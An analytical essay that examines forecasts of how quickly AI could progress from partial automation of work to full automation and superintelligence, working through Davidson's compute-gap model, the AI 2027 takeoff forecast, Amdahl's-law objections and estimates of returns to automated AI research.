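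This variety is the best reason to expect a large gap. An AI can be far ahead of people at one task and far behind at another, so it may automate the first fifth of the economy long before the last. When researchers extrapolated the results of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks, they found that the easiest benchmark needed four to five orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest. Davidson subtracts about one order of magnitude for better scaling methods and adds two because real jobs differ more than benchmarks do, for an estimate of about five orders of magnitude. Training methods also differ in how much compute they need. AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft II, was about the same size as the first GPT model but took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train. The gap could be very wide if some jobs need that kind of training and others don't. The post also points out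 that humanity may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that came nowhere near automating all of it.

Training compute may also depend on how long an AI must work before it learns whether it did well. If feedback comes after one second for the easy tasks and after one year for the hard ones, training on the hard ones could take 30 million times as much compute, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he doubts that the feedback delay is a useful concept and doesn't know whether it would differ so much between the two kinds of AI.

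Comparisons with brains suggest a small gap. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains. If that difference is enough to take an animal from performing less than 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them, the gap is one or two orders of magnitude of training compute. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 such steps, or around 110 points, which would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. Training compute rises with roughly the square of a model's size, so a model ten times as large would need about 100 times the compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude.

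This extrapolation goes far beyond any brain that exists, and evidence from AI suggests that more compute would be needed. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and estimates that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about one standard deviation of human ability, with large error bars. The 110 IQ points are a little over seven standard deviations, so at Redwood's rate they would require about seven orders of magnitude instead of two. Exam scores are an imperfect guide to usefulness at work, but they come from the kind of system whose progress Davidson wants to predict.

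Finally, the way jobs combine tasks could make the milestone come late, close to full automation. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and an employer can't use an AI until it can do 80 of the 90, because splitting the job between a person and a machine is too much trouble. AI would then have hardly any economic effect until it could do most of the basic tasks, and soon afterwards it could do nearly every job. Companies can reorganise work to make partial automation easier, but this usually takes decades, and Davidson's definition allows them one year.

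He rates the importance of each consideration from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Upper limit only | 5 |
| What AI could not yet do in 2022 | Limits how early the milestone can be | 3 |
| Time before feedback | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between domains | About 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
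| Animal brains | About 3, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Human brains | 2 to 3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller | 4 |

The weighted average of the five rows with a central number is 4.2. Davidson's best guess is 4, and he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8. (*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the range as 1 to 9, with values around 4 most likely.) His guess falls to 2 or 3 if 10^30 FLOP would be enough for full automation and rises to 5 or 6 if it takes 10^38 or more.

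The reviewer objects to averaging these numbers. Brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale and ignore how uneven AI's abilities are, so they can only give a lower limit on the gap. A lower limit of two is consistent with an estimate of five. The reviewer also doubts that progress within one domain is relevant, because the question is how far the easiest useful task is from the hardest.

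This is a good objection, although Davidson had already raised the brain-based numbers to allow for it. Without the two brain rows, the average is five orders of magnitude. The difficulty of partly automating jobs would pull that down somewhat, so the best guess might move by half an order of magnitude or a little more. That is small compared with the range of plausible values, which spans a factor of ten million.

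### From orders of magnitude to years

The speed at which a project crosses the gap is the sum of the three growth rates behind effective compute:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent).

Davidson expects software to improve at 31% a year and the world's spending on AI chips to grow at 22% a year once investors understand what AI is worth. He expects FLOP per dollar to grow at about 23% a year at first, then faster as money flows into chip design. These are continuous growth rates, so dividing them by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts them to orders of magnitude a year. Together they come to roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, his long-run rate. The share of the world's chips used in one training run also grows at 72% a year for as long as it can, which brings his early rate to about 0.7.

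The eight years of his simplest calculation come from letting the rising share cover one of the four orders of magnitude, while the other three take about 7.5 years at 0.4 a year. His main result is a median of about three years, and he gets there in several steps:

| Calculation | Gap | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, human researchers only | 4 orders | 8 years |
| Full model, human researchers only | 4 orders | 12 years |
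| Full model with help from AI | 4 orders | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3.3 orders | 4 years |
| The same, where AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3.3 orders | 3 years |

His Full Takeoff Model simulates the economy in small time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, works out which tasks AI can do at that level, and lets AI do them in software research, chip design and the rest of the economy. It then updates software, chips and spending for the next step. When run with only human researchers, the model gives a longer time than the simple sum because it includes bottlenecks the sum leaves out.

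Help from AI reduces the 12 years to 5. When AI takes over half of the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work done. There can also be many more AIs than there were people, so more work goes into the automated half than before. Each additional AI helps less, because progress is limited by the tasks people still do. If AI does a share x of the tasks, output is multiplied by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3 under Davidson's formula. That is between 2 and 8 times for half of the tasks, and between 1.25 and about 2 times for a fifth.

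A simple calculation shows where a reduction of this size can come from. Suppose the share of tasks left to people falls evenly from 80% to zero across the gap, and research speeds up by the smaller of the two amounts, 1/(1 − x). Each stretch of the gap then takes time proportional to the share still left to people. That share averages 40%, and 40% of 12 years is a little under 5. The calculation leaves out several parts of the full model, such as the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the close agreement is partly luck. Most of the saving comes late. The first half of the gap takes three quarters of the time, so a forecast based on the early pace would overestimate how long the rest will take.

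The drop from five years to four comes from a smaller compute gap, not from speed. Davidson excluded any simulation whose inputs implied that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This removed many combinations of a low requirement with a large gap, and the median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude. People who quote the report often pair its two best-known numbers, four orders of magnitude and three years, but the estimate that matches four orders of magnitude is five years.

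The gap takes less than 0.8 years to cross in 10% of simulations and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. Davidson's own range is wider, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He thinks the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use, which would make most crossings around 30% longer. He also sees about a 6% chance of a sudden jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, which could close even a wide gap quickly.

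### Does the starting point matter?

The arbitrary choice of 20% greatly affects the result. With his best guesses, the model places automating 5% of tasks 5.4 orders of magnitude below full automation, automating 10% 4.9 orders below, and automating 50% 2.3 orders below. Starting at 5% instead of 50% therefore makes the remaining effort more than 1,000 times as large under the same assumptions about AI.

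The same numbers allow a rough estimate for the automated coder. If coding is half of the work in AI research, an AI that can do all of the coding and nothing else is at 50%, and about 2.3 orders of magnitude of training compute remain. The real figure could be quite different, because an AI that good at coding could presumably do some of the other research too, and because the model spreads tasks along the scale using an untested formula.

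Counting backwards from full automation avoids the need to choose a starting point such as 20%, though the results still depend on the end point. In the median simulation, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks in the last year.

### Why a larger gap can bring AGI sooner

In Davidson's model, a faster crossing goes with a later AGI, and a larger gap usually brings AGI sooner. If full automation needs 10^36 FLOP, a gap of four orders of magnitude puts the milestone at 10^32, while a gap of six puts it at 10^30. Developers reach the lower milestone years earlier, and from then on AI helps them with the remaining work. The reviewer found this so confusing that they asked Davidson to point it out wherever it might come up. The result holds only if everything else stays the same.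 If the gap is large because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, AI will also help less, and AGI could come later.

Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks also lowers it for the easiest ones, which is harder to defend. Suppose someone decides that the last tasks are harder than Davidson thought and raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39, but leaves the 20% milestone at 10^32. Nothing about the easy tasks has changed, but the model's code places every level of automation with one formula that stretches the whole scale, so the compute needed for 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about 12. Investors in the model respond when AI can do 6% of tasks, which now happens about two and a half years sooner. If the requirements for the easy tasks are held fixed, the crossing takes 11 years instead of 8.6. Some stretching may be justified, since if the hard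 tasks are spread out, the easy ones probably are too. But the amount is an accident of the formula, so anyone who enters an unusual gap should check how the early milestones have moved.

### Five arguments for longer timelines

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* accepts that investment and automation will reinforce each other but gives five reasons why Davidson's dates are too early. Most of these reasons concern the speed of progress and would not change the gap in training compute.

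The first concerns data, which Davidson's equation leaves out. The web is filling up with text written by AI, and models trained on such text can lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. Publishers are withdrawing their material, and lawsuits could make existing datasets illegal to use. Davidson concedes that the omission matters and suggests that in a better model, developers could cross the gap with either compute or data. The problem is less serious for coding, because a computer can check whether a program works and developers can produce unlimited practice problems. It is more serious for work that only an expert can judge, which is much of what remains after coding.

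The review's second argument is that systems like those of 2020 cannot reason abstractly about unfamiliar situations, and that no amount of compute will change this. If so, no finite amount of compute will close the gap without a breakthrough. The evidence it cites is from 2022 and 2023, and newer results undercut it. Greenblatt found in 2026 that an AI could do months of useful work on a large software project, which makes it more than a tool for making people a bit more productive. In the same tests, the AI showed poor judgment about priorities, so a weaker version of the argument may survive.

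The review's third point is that automation will raise economic output less than Davidson assumes, leaving less money for AI. This probably matters little for most of the crossing. In his model, if economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster, which adds less than 0.02 orders of magnitude a year to a speed of at least 0.4.

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double progress, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Davidson's model includes a penalty for this, but according to the review, he set it too low. A higher penalty delays full automation in the model from 2040 to 2045. In his own tests, only the training requirement and the gap affected the speed of the crossing more than this penalty did.

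Finally, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, could set development back by about 20 months. Experts surveyed in April 2023 put the chance of an attack within a year at nearly 24% on average, but none came.

### Newer data

The original model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year before investors recognize AI's potential. Epoch AI's later estimates, based on data up to 2024, imply about twelvefold growth a year. Without help from AI, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes ten years to cross at the slower rate and 3.7 years at the faster one. Using the faster rate in the model moves full automation from about 2040 to late 2034.

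A second change has a similar effect on the date but rests on weaker evidence. If the best AI of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and the spacing between levels of automation stays as Davidson set it, full automation needs only about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than he assumed. With both changes, the model gives a date of late 2028. A starting share of 1%, wider spacing and a sharp slowdown in computing give about 2036. A share of 10% with narrower spacing gives the end of 2026, which is very hard to believe given the evidence in the previous section.

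This newer data shows how fast developers are moving and, with a good deal of guesswork, where they are now, but it doesn't measure the gap. The model adds an assumed gap to find the end point, so an error of two orders of magnitude in the gap puts the end point off by the same amount.

In 2025 Epoch AI, which also programmed Davidson's model, released an economic model called GATE. Like Davidson's model, GATE assumes that the share of tasks AI can automate rises with effective compute. The main difference is that Davidson assumes spending takes off once AI can do 6% of tasks, while GATE calculates how much investment would be worthwhile given what automation will earn later. This is an improvement, since Davidson describes his own assumptions about investment as makeshift. But the relation between compute and automation is still an assumption that the user supplies, so agreement between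 the two models is not independent evidence about the size of the gap.

### Is one number enough?

The framework assumes that effective compute determines what an AI can do. This requires an algorithmic improvement to be equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale. The reviewer doubted that it is, citing experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, and at 10^36 FLOP it would be about 150 times as large as at 10^24. A few more inventions like the transformer could make the distance to full automation much shorter than measurements on small models suggest.

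The gap may also depend on how much thinking time the model gets. A model often does better if it can write many answers and choose the best, and OpenAI found that picking from 100 attempts at mathematics problems helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimates that more thinking could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. He left this out of his main results, which the reviewer considered a serious mistake. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and a developer measures the milestone with little thinking time, most of the gap might disappear when the developer allows more.

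Greenblatt estimates that time horizons differ 40- to 60-fold between kinds of AI development work, which makes a single number for the compute gap look even less adequate. Developers can also aim post-training at particular kinds of task, so two models with equal effective compute can be good at different things. Each ability would then have its own gap. A project could need almost no more compute for coding but several orders of magnitude more for research judgment, and its distance from a given threshold would depend on which of these abilities the danger requires.

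## How many years of human research lie beyond the milestone?

An effective compute gap gives little idea of what researchers would have to do to cross it. Forecasters can also express the distance in human-only time, the number of years the research would take without AI help. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates this time for every step from superhuman coding to superintelligence. It accompanies AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's widely read scenario in which all those steps together take less than a year.

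They then divide the human-only time by a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. "Software" means the algorithms and data that turn compute into a capable AI. The imagined company keeps the same number of researchers and the same chips, and trains no later model with more compute than the superhuman coder had. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave out new hardware because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while better chips take a long time to produce in quantity. Their estimates in years therefore can't be compared directly with Davidson's orders of magnitude, which developers cross partly by buying more chips.

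They also fix the size of the human team used for comparison, based on what they expect the leading company to have. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by laying off the people its AI had made redundant.

### Four milestones and 118 years

The forecast starts at the *superhuman coder*. This AI does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best programmer and 30 times as fast. Using 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. People still decide which experiments to run. The *superhuman AI researcher* has the same advantages in speed and numbers but matches the best human at all of AI research, including research taste.

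The *superintelligent AI researcher* is twice as far above the company's best human researcher in AI research skill, on a logarithmic scale, as that person is above the median researcher. If the best researcher's work is worth five times the median researcher's, this AI's work is worth 25 times the best researcher's. *Superintelligence* means a similar lead over the best professionals in every cognitive field.

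| Step | Human-only time, median (80% interval) | Progress multiplier, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 |

The medians add up to 118 years of human research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, so they expect AI to do this work in about 13 months. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

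### What a superhuman coder still lacks

The first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the human-only time is zero. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this a 15% chance, since people are bad at guessing which skills are hard for machines, and coding may be the last one they acquire.

They see a 25% chance of a gap that developers can close with new training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and is rewarded for success. A model could practise managing a team of superhuman coders, replicating a published paper or predicting an experiment's result. They think human engineers would need about two years (80% interval of one to four years) to build and test these environments.

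They see a 30% chance that the new training would also take much more compute than the coder's did, perhaps because the model has to practise on research projects that last for years of its own subjective time. In that case, because the hardware is fixed, researchers would first have to find ways to reduce the compute it needs, which would take about five years (2 to 15).

The remaining 30% is for the case where closing the gap requires new science. Research may require learning from far less data than coding does, or the methods that produced the coder may work only where a computer can check the answer, which it can rarely do for research. The estimate for this case is again about five years (2 to 15), because AI researchers have overcome many similar barriers in the past decade.

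The combined distribution has a median of four years if the gap isn't zero. It is a fair summary of these cases, though it cuts off some of the upper tail. A plain mixture of the cases would put the top of the interval at about 12 years instead of 10, and a later passage in the forecast gives 20.

It is harder to say whether the cases themselves are reasonable. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles big enough to block a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have blocked a superhuman coder, so if the coder exists, most of them must be gone. This is a good argument if the coder's skills are general, but a much weaker one if developers build it by training heavily on code that a computer can check. Greenblatt's tests, in which AI did far better at easily checked software work than at research, suggest that such a narrow coder is a real possibility.

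### Where the 19 and 95 years come from

Nobody can list what a superhuman researcher lacks compared with a superintelligent one, so the forecast extrapolates. It assumes every doubling of the total research done so far multiplies the value of the AI's research work by the same factor. This implies diminishing returns, because the next doubling takes 10 years when the field has 10 years of research behind it and 20 years when it has 20.

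Kokotajlo and Lifland begin with an AI as good as the company's median researcher. They assume that building one takes accumulated research equal to about 10 years at the 2025 pace, and that reaching the superhuman AI researcher takes 5 more years (80% interval 1 to 25). They add a year to the four from the previous step because they expect AI to match the median researcher slightly before the superhuman coder arrives.

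Going from the median researcher to the best therefore multiplies the stock by 15/10, or 1.5. The superintelligent researcher is by definition twice as far again on the logarithmic scale, so getting there takes twice as many doublings of the stock, which means multiplying it by 1.5 two more times:

15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years.

With a stock of S years at the median researcher and E further years to the superhuman one, the general formula is

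(S + E) × ((S + E)/S)² − (S + E).

Its result depends heavily on E:

| Years from median to superhuman AI researcher | Years from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 60 |
| 25 | 394 |

The forecast's interval of 2.3 to 380 years comes almost entirely from applying this formula to 1 and 25. The size of the initial stock matters less. Doubling it to 20 years would lower the result from 19 years to 14, and halving it would raise the result to 30.

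The last step uses the same method. Lifland estimates that outclassing a whole field instead of one company takes three quarters of the previous jump in skill, and that extending this skill from AI research to all other cognitive tasks takes another half a jump. He raises the total from 1.25 jumps to 1.5 because he expects diminishing returns. Each jump multiplies the research stock by 2.25, so 1.5 jumps from a stock of 34 years require about 80 more years of research. The published median of 95 years comes from a simulation that varies all the inputs.

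The upper limit of a million years comes from putting two very uncertain numbers into an exponential. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this limit is probably too high, but they don't rule out that software progress on fixed hardware would nearly stop before superintelligence.

The half jump for all other tasks has very little justification. When a reader said so, Lifland replied that an AI that can manage long and varied research projects should be able to manage other long projects too, and that an AI that learns quickly could pick up whatever knowledge it lacks. He said this reasoning wasn't in the forecast because "we didn't get around to it".

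In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland calls the years of human-only research the biggest weakness of the method because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. A researcher can imagine having a tenth of the compute, but hardly anyone has a useful intuition about how long today's staff would take to turn a superhuman AI researcher into a superintelligent one.

### From years of work to months on the calendar

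AI improves during each step, so the multiplier rises. Four years of work would take 0.8 years at the starting multiplier of 5 and 0.16 years at the final multiplier of 25, so the actual time must fall between the two.

The forecast assumes that the multiplier grows exponentially. If it does so over time, from m₁ to m₂ in T years, then the work completed is the area under the curve, T(m₂ − m₁)/ln(m₂/m₁). Setting this equal to E, the years of human effort, gives

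T = E × ln(m₂/m₁) / (m₂ − m₁).

For the first step this is 4 × 1.61/20, or 0.32 years, close to the forecast's simulated median of 0.3. For the later steps the formula gives less time than the simulation. The fit is better if the multiplier grows exponentially with the *share of the work done*:

T = E × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁).

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier grows with time | Multiplier grows with work done | Simulated median |
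|---|---|---|---|---|
| To superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 0.32 years | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 0.19 years | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligence | 95 | 0.11 years | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

Allowing for the 15% chance that the first gap is zero lowers it from 0.40 years to about 0.33, so the second formula matches all three results. That formula also makes more sense, because how much an AI can help depends on how far the research has progressed, not on the date.

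The simulated medians add up to only nine months, four less than the forecast's median for the whole journey. The distributions have long upper tails, and a delay in any one step delays superintelligence. (For the second step, the forecast prints an upper limit of 56 years. This is probably a misprint for 5.6, which fits both the formula and the forecast's own range of dates.)

The last step contains four fifths of the human effort but takes only about a fifth of the time. Adding 50 years of human research to that step would delay superintelligence by about a month, while adding just five years to the first step would delay it by six months, because AI isn't yet much help at that stage. The best way to improve the forecast is therefore to focus on what a superhuman coder lacks, which is also the part researchers can best study today.

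### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and think about the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much a company could speed up research with almost unlimited code. It could give all its chips to the most urgent project, because the next experiment would always be ready (a speed-up of 1.5 to 3). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2), and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one AI might share blind spots, which could reduce the gain (0.8 to 1). Multiplying these factors gives an overall speed-up of 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

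The same method gives a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher (90% interval 130 to 1,900). They reject this because it feels too high and use 25 instead, based on two estimates that rely more on surveys.

One of these estimates begins with a company whose staff work 30 times as fast, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 0.6 times their current speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 0.4 for leading AI companies, where experiments need more compute, and extrapolate to 0.22 with a thirtieth of the compute. Multiplying 30 by 0.22 gives about 7. They then multiply by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the loss of diversity, which gives 26.

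The extrapolation contains a small error, as 0.4 to the power of log₁₀ 30 is 0.26, not 0.22. The reduction from 0.6 to 0.4 matters more, because without it the 7 would have been 14 and the final multiplier about 50.

Even 0.4 may be too generous when extrapolated. The same six people in the poll said that ten times *more* compute would speed them up by a factor of only 1.18, so compute seems to matter more the scarcer it gets. Superhuman researchers would have far less compute per hour of thought than anyone in the poll was imagining.

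The factor of 2.5 comes from eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person instead of the median one, and their median answer was 6.25. Real companies employ people of mixed ability, so Kokotajlo and Lifland take the square root, which is 2.5.

For the other estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland use an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how many times faster AI would progress if each company had 30 copies of every employee, all working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this mean because the question covered all AI progress, and only about half of that comes from software. They then multiply by 2.5, as before, to get 24.

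They were surprised that the two results were so close. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same figure of 2.5 from the same eight people, and both include large adjustments by the forecasters. When the five employees estimated the separate benefits, the product was 14, nearly three times their direct answer, which suggests that breaking a speed-up into parts produces numbers that are too high. This casts doubt on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, which comes from that method alone.

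The higher multipliers have even less support. The eight friends thought that research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25 between a company of median researchers and a company of the best. The superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so its multiplier is 10 times 25, or 250. Another factor of 8 gives 2,000 for superintelligence. All this assumes that better taste helps as much above the human range as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of diminishing returns among the best researchers. That is reasonable evidence within the human range, but eight answers are weak support for extrapolating by a factor of 80 beyond it.

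The simulation uses fixed multipliers, so the intervals around its dates reflect only uncertainty in human-only time. If the superhuman researcher's multiplier is 8, the bottom of the range in the first survey-based estimate, and the two later multipliers are proportionally lower, the second formula gives a total of about two years for the three steps instead of ten months.

Only the first multiplier, the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect of a superhuman coder, might be testable soon. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 from autumn 2026 would have to roughly triple to reach it.

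### Slower forecasts with the same method

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch for estimates. Four of them gave 0.55 years for the first step (80% interval 0 to 2.1), almost twice the simulated median. For the second step, three of them gave one year (0.1 to 2.1) instead of 0.3.

FutureSearch expected this second step to need less human research than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, with a median of 11.5 years (1.75 to 27) instead of 19. Dividing these medians by the calendar times gives a rough average multiplier of 11.5 for FutureSearch and 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The disagreement is therefore about how much AI will help. FutureSearch's implied average is less than half the multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland use for the start of the step.

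Lifland has since become more cautious too. He told AXRP that his median estimate of the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years and his 80th percentile was probably ten. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, because an automated coder doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as the people it replaces. He also bases his newer numbers on the revised model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

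### Amdahl's law

If a share s of the work in a process continues at the old pace, the whole process can go at most 1/s times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. This rule from computer engineering is called Amdahl's law. A multiplier of 25 means that at most 4% of AI research can still go at human speed. For a multiplier of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, or a little over a minute in a 40-hour week.

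Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research shouldn't be treated as a fixed list of steps. Suppose that running experiments takes half of the researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up. According to Amdahl's law, research can then go at most twice as fast. But if the AI chooses experiments that are ten times as informative, research advances much more than twice as fast, even though each experiment takes as long as before.

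*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* disputes this because developing a model also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and supervising training runs, and choosing better experiments can't make up for delays in all of these. It adds that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, so AI would probably acquire it late, after most of the speed-up was supposed to have begun. In its example, AI can't help with ten of the 200 activities that make up AI research. If those ten are 1% of the work, the multiplier can't exceed 100.

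Greenblatt replied in the comments that the definitions rule this out, because a superhuman AI researcher matches the best people even at tasks that would otherwise be bottlenecks, and works 30 times as fast. The ten activities would therefore also speed up 30-fold, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. The critic accepts this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdraws the objection in its original form.

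Greenblatt is right about the superhuman AI researcher, but his answer doesn't apply to the superhuman coder, because people still choose the experiments at that stage. If coding is half of the work and becomes 100 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a multiplier of just under 2. Reaching 5 depends entirely on companies reorganising their research around abundant code. That is plausible, and Lifland says the multiplier can reach about 15 in the newer model with unlimited coding labour, but nobody has seen a company do it. The objection matters most here because this first step affects the timeline most.

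Greenblatt thinks compute will be the serious constraint later on, since faster researchers don't make the chips any faster. A year's worth of human progress takes two weeks at a multiplier of 25 and less than four and a half hours at 2,000. Medium-sized experiments at AI companies now commonly run overnight, so at the higher multiplier the AI would have to learn as much as people learn in a year before one such experiment had finished.

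He believes that much better taste and flawless implementation could make a given amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He reasons that the best employee is perhaps ten times better at using compute than the median one, and that an AI twice as far above the best employee as the best is above the median would be 100 times better still. He admits that this extrapolation looks aggressive. He considers the forecast's multipliers too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and he expects a somewhat slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland do.

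The definitions that answer the Amdahl objection also make the milestones harder to reach. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. The critic had imagined something much narrower and now suspects that the estimate of four years from coder to researcher is too short. If the estimate should be ten years, the first step takes about a year instead of five months.

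The critic also suggests lengthening the estimates because big projects nearly always take longer than planned. Greenblatt agrees that this could apply to the human-only times. It wouldn't change the multipliers, since people working without AI would run into the same surprises. Lifland accepts that his method resembles planning and may share this bias, but his past forecasts suggest the opposite bias. Over the previous three years, he had moved his median date for AGI from around 2060 to about 2031.

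## How much does AI research done by AI shorten the remaining time?

An AI that helps build its successor makes the next improvement arrive sooner, and the successor can help even more. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. The remaining time depends heavily on which effect is stronger, because a project could make the last improvements many times faster than the first ones, or more slowly.

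*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, explains this with an imaginary company that has fully automated its research. Its chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing.

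Suppose instead that each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then needs three papers, which take a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. Each doubling is faster than the last if it needs less than twice as many papers, and slower if it needs more.

Eth and Davidson use the term *software intelligence explosion* for progress that keeps accelerating in this way on a fixed stock of chips. In practice, companies would presumably keep buying chips, so AI progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone weren't enough to accelerate it.

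### Returns to research

The usual measure of this feedback is *r*, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work ever done in the field. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, whether by running more copies of the AI or better ones.

To double the software once, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Meanwhile the AI has become twice as productive. If b is the length of each doubling relative to the previous one, then

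b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is above 1, b is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is 3, for instance, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so after a first doubling of one month, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and after the same first doubling, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

Even in the slower case, five doublings in ten months make the software about 30 times as good. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to a year of AI progress at the time they wrote, including gains from new hardware. Progress slows down when r is below 1, but a threshold a few doublings away could still be reached in less than a year.

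The formula also does not account for researchers duplicating work. According to Eth and Davidson, including this effect brings every path closer to the steady growth that r = 1 would produce.

### Why acceleration can matter more than the gap

If each doubling takes b times as long as the last, n doublings take (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b) times as long as the first one. If the first takes a month, the results in months are:

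| Doublings of software | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (32-fold) | 2.8 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 (about 1,000-fold) | 3.2 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 (about 1,000,000-fold) | 3.3 | 20 | 187 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks ten doublings remain when the true number is 20, and so underestimates the remaining effort by a factor of 1,000. The threshold then arrives about three days later than forecast if b is 0.7, but more than 13 years later if b is 1.2. Even if only ten doublings remain, they take eight times as long when b is 1.2 as when it is 0.7.

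For a short gap, b matters much less, and the length of the first doubling matters most. Two doublings take 1.7 months if b is 0.7 and 2.2 months if b is 1.2. Eth and Davidson expect the first doubling to be much shorter than those before full automation, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. They guess that software efficiency, which doubled about every six months when they wrote, would then double every one or two months.

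b also can't stay below 1 forever, since there must be some limit to what software can get out of a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit just above human ability. On common estimates, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while developers were already training models with close to 10^26. If those estimates are right, closing that difference would give six or seven doublings in training efficiency just to match how efficiently people learn.

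### Estimates from the history of software

Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, the training compute needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The analysis they rely on measures effort by the number of people publishing in the field and gives a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

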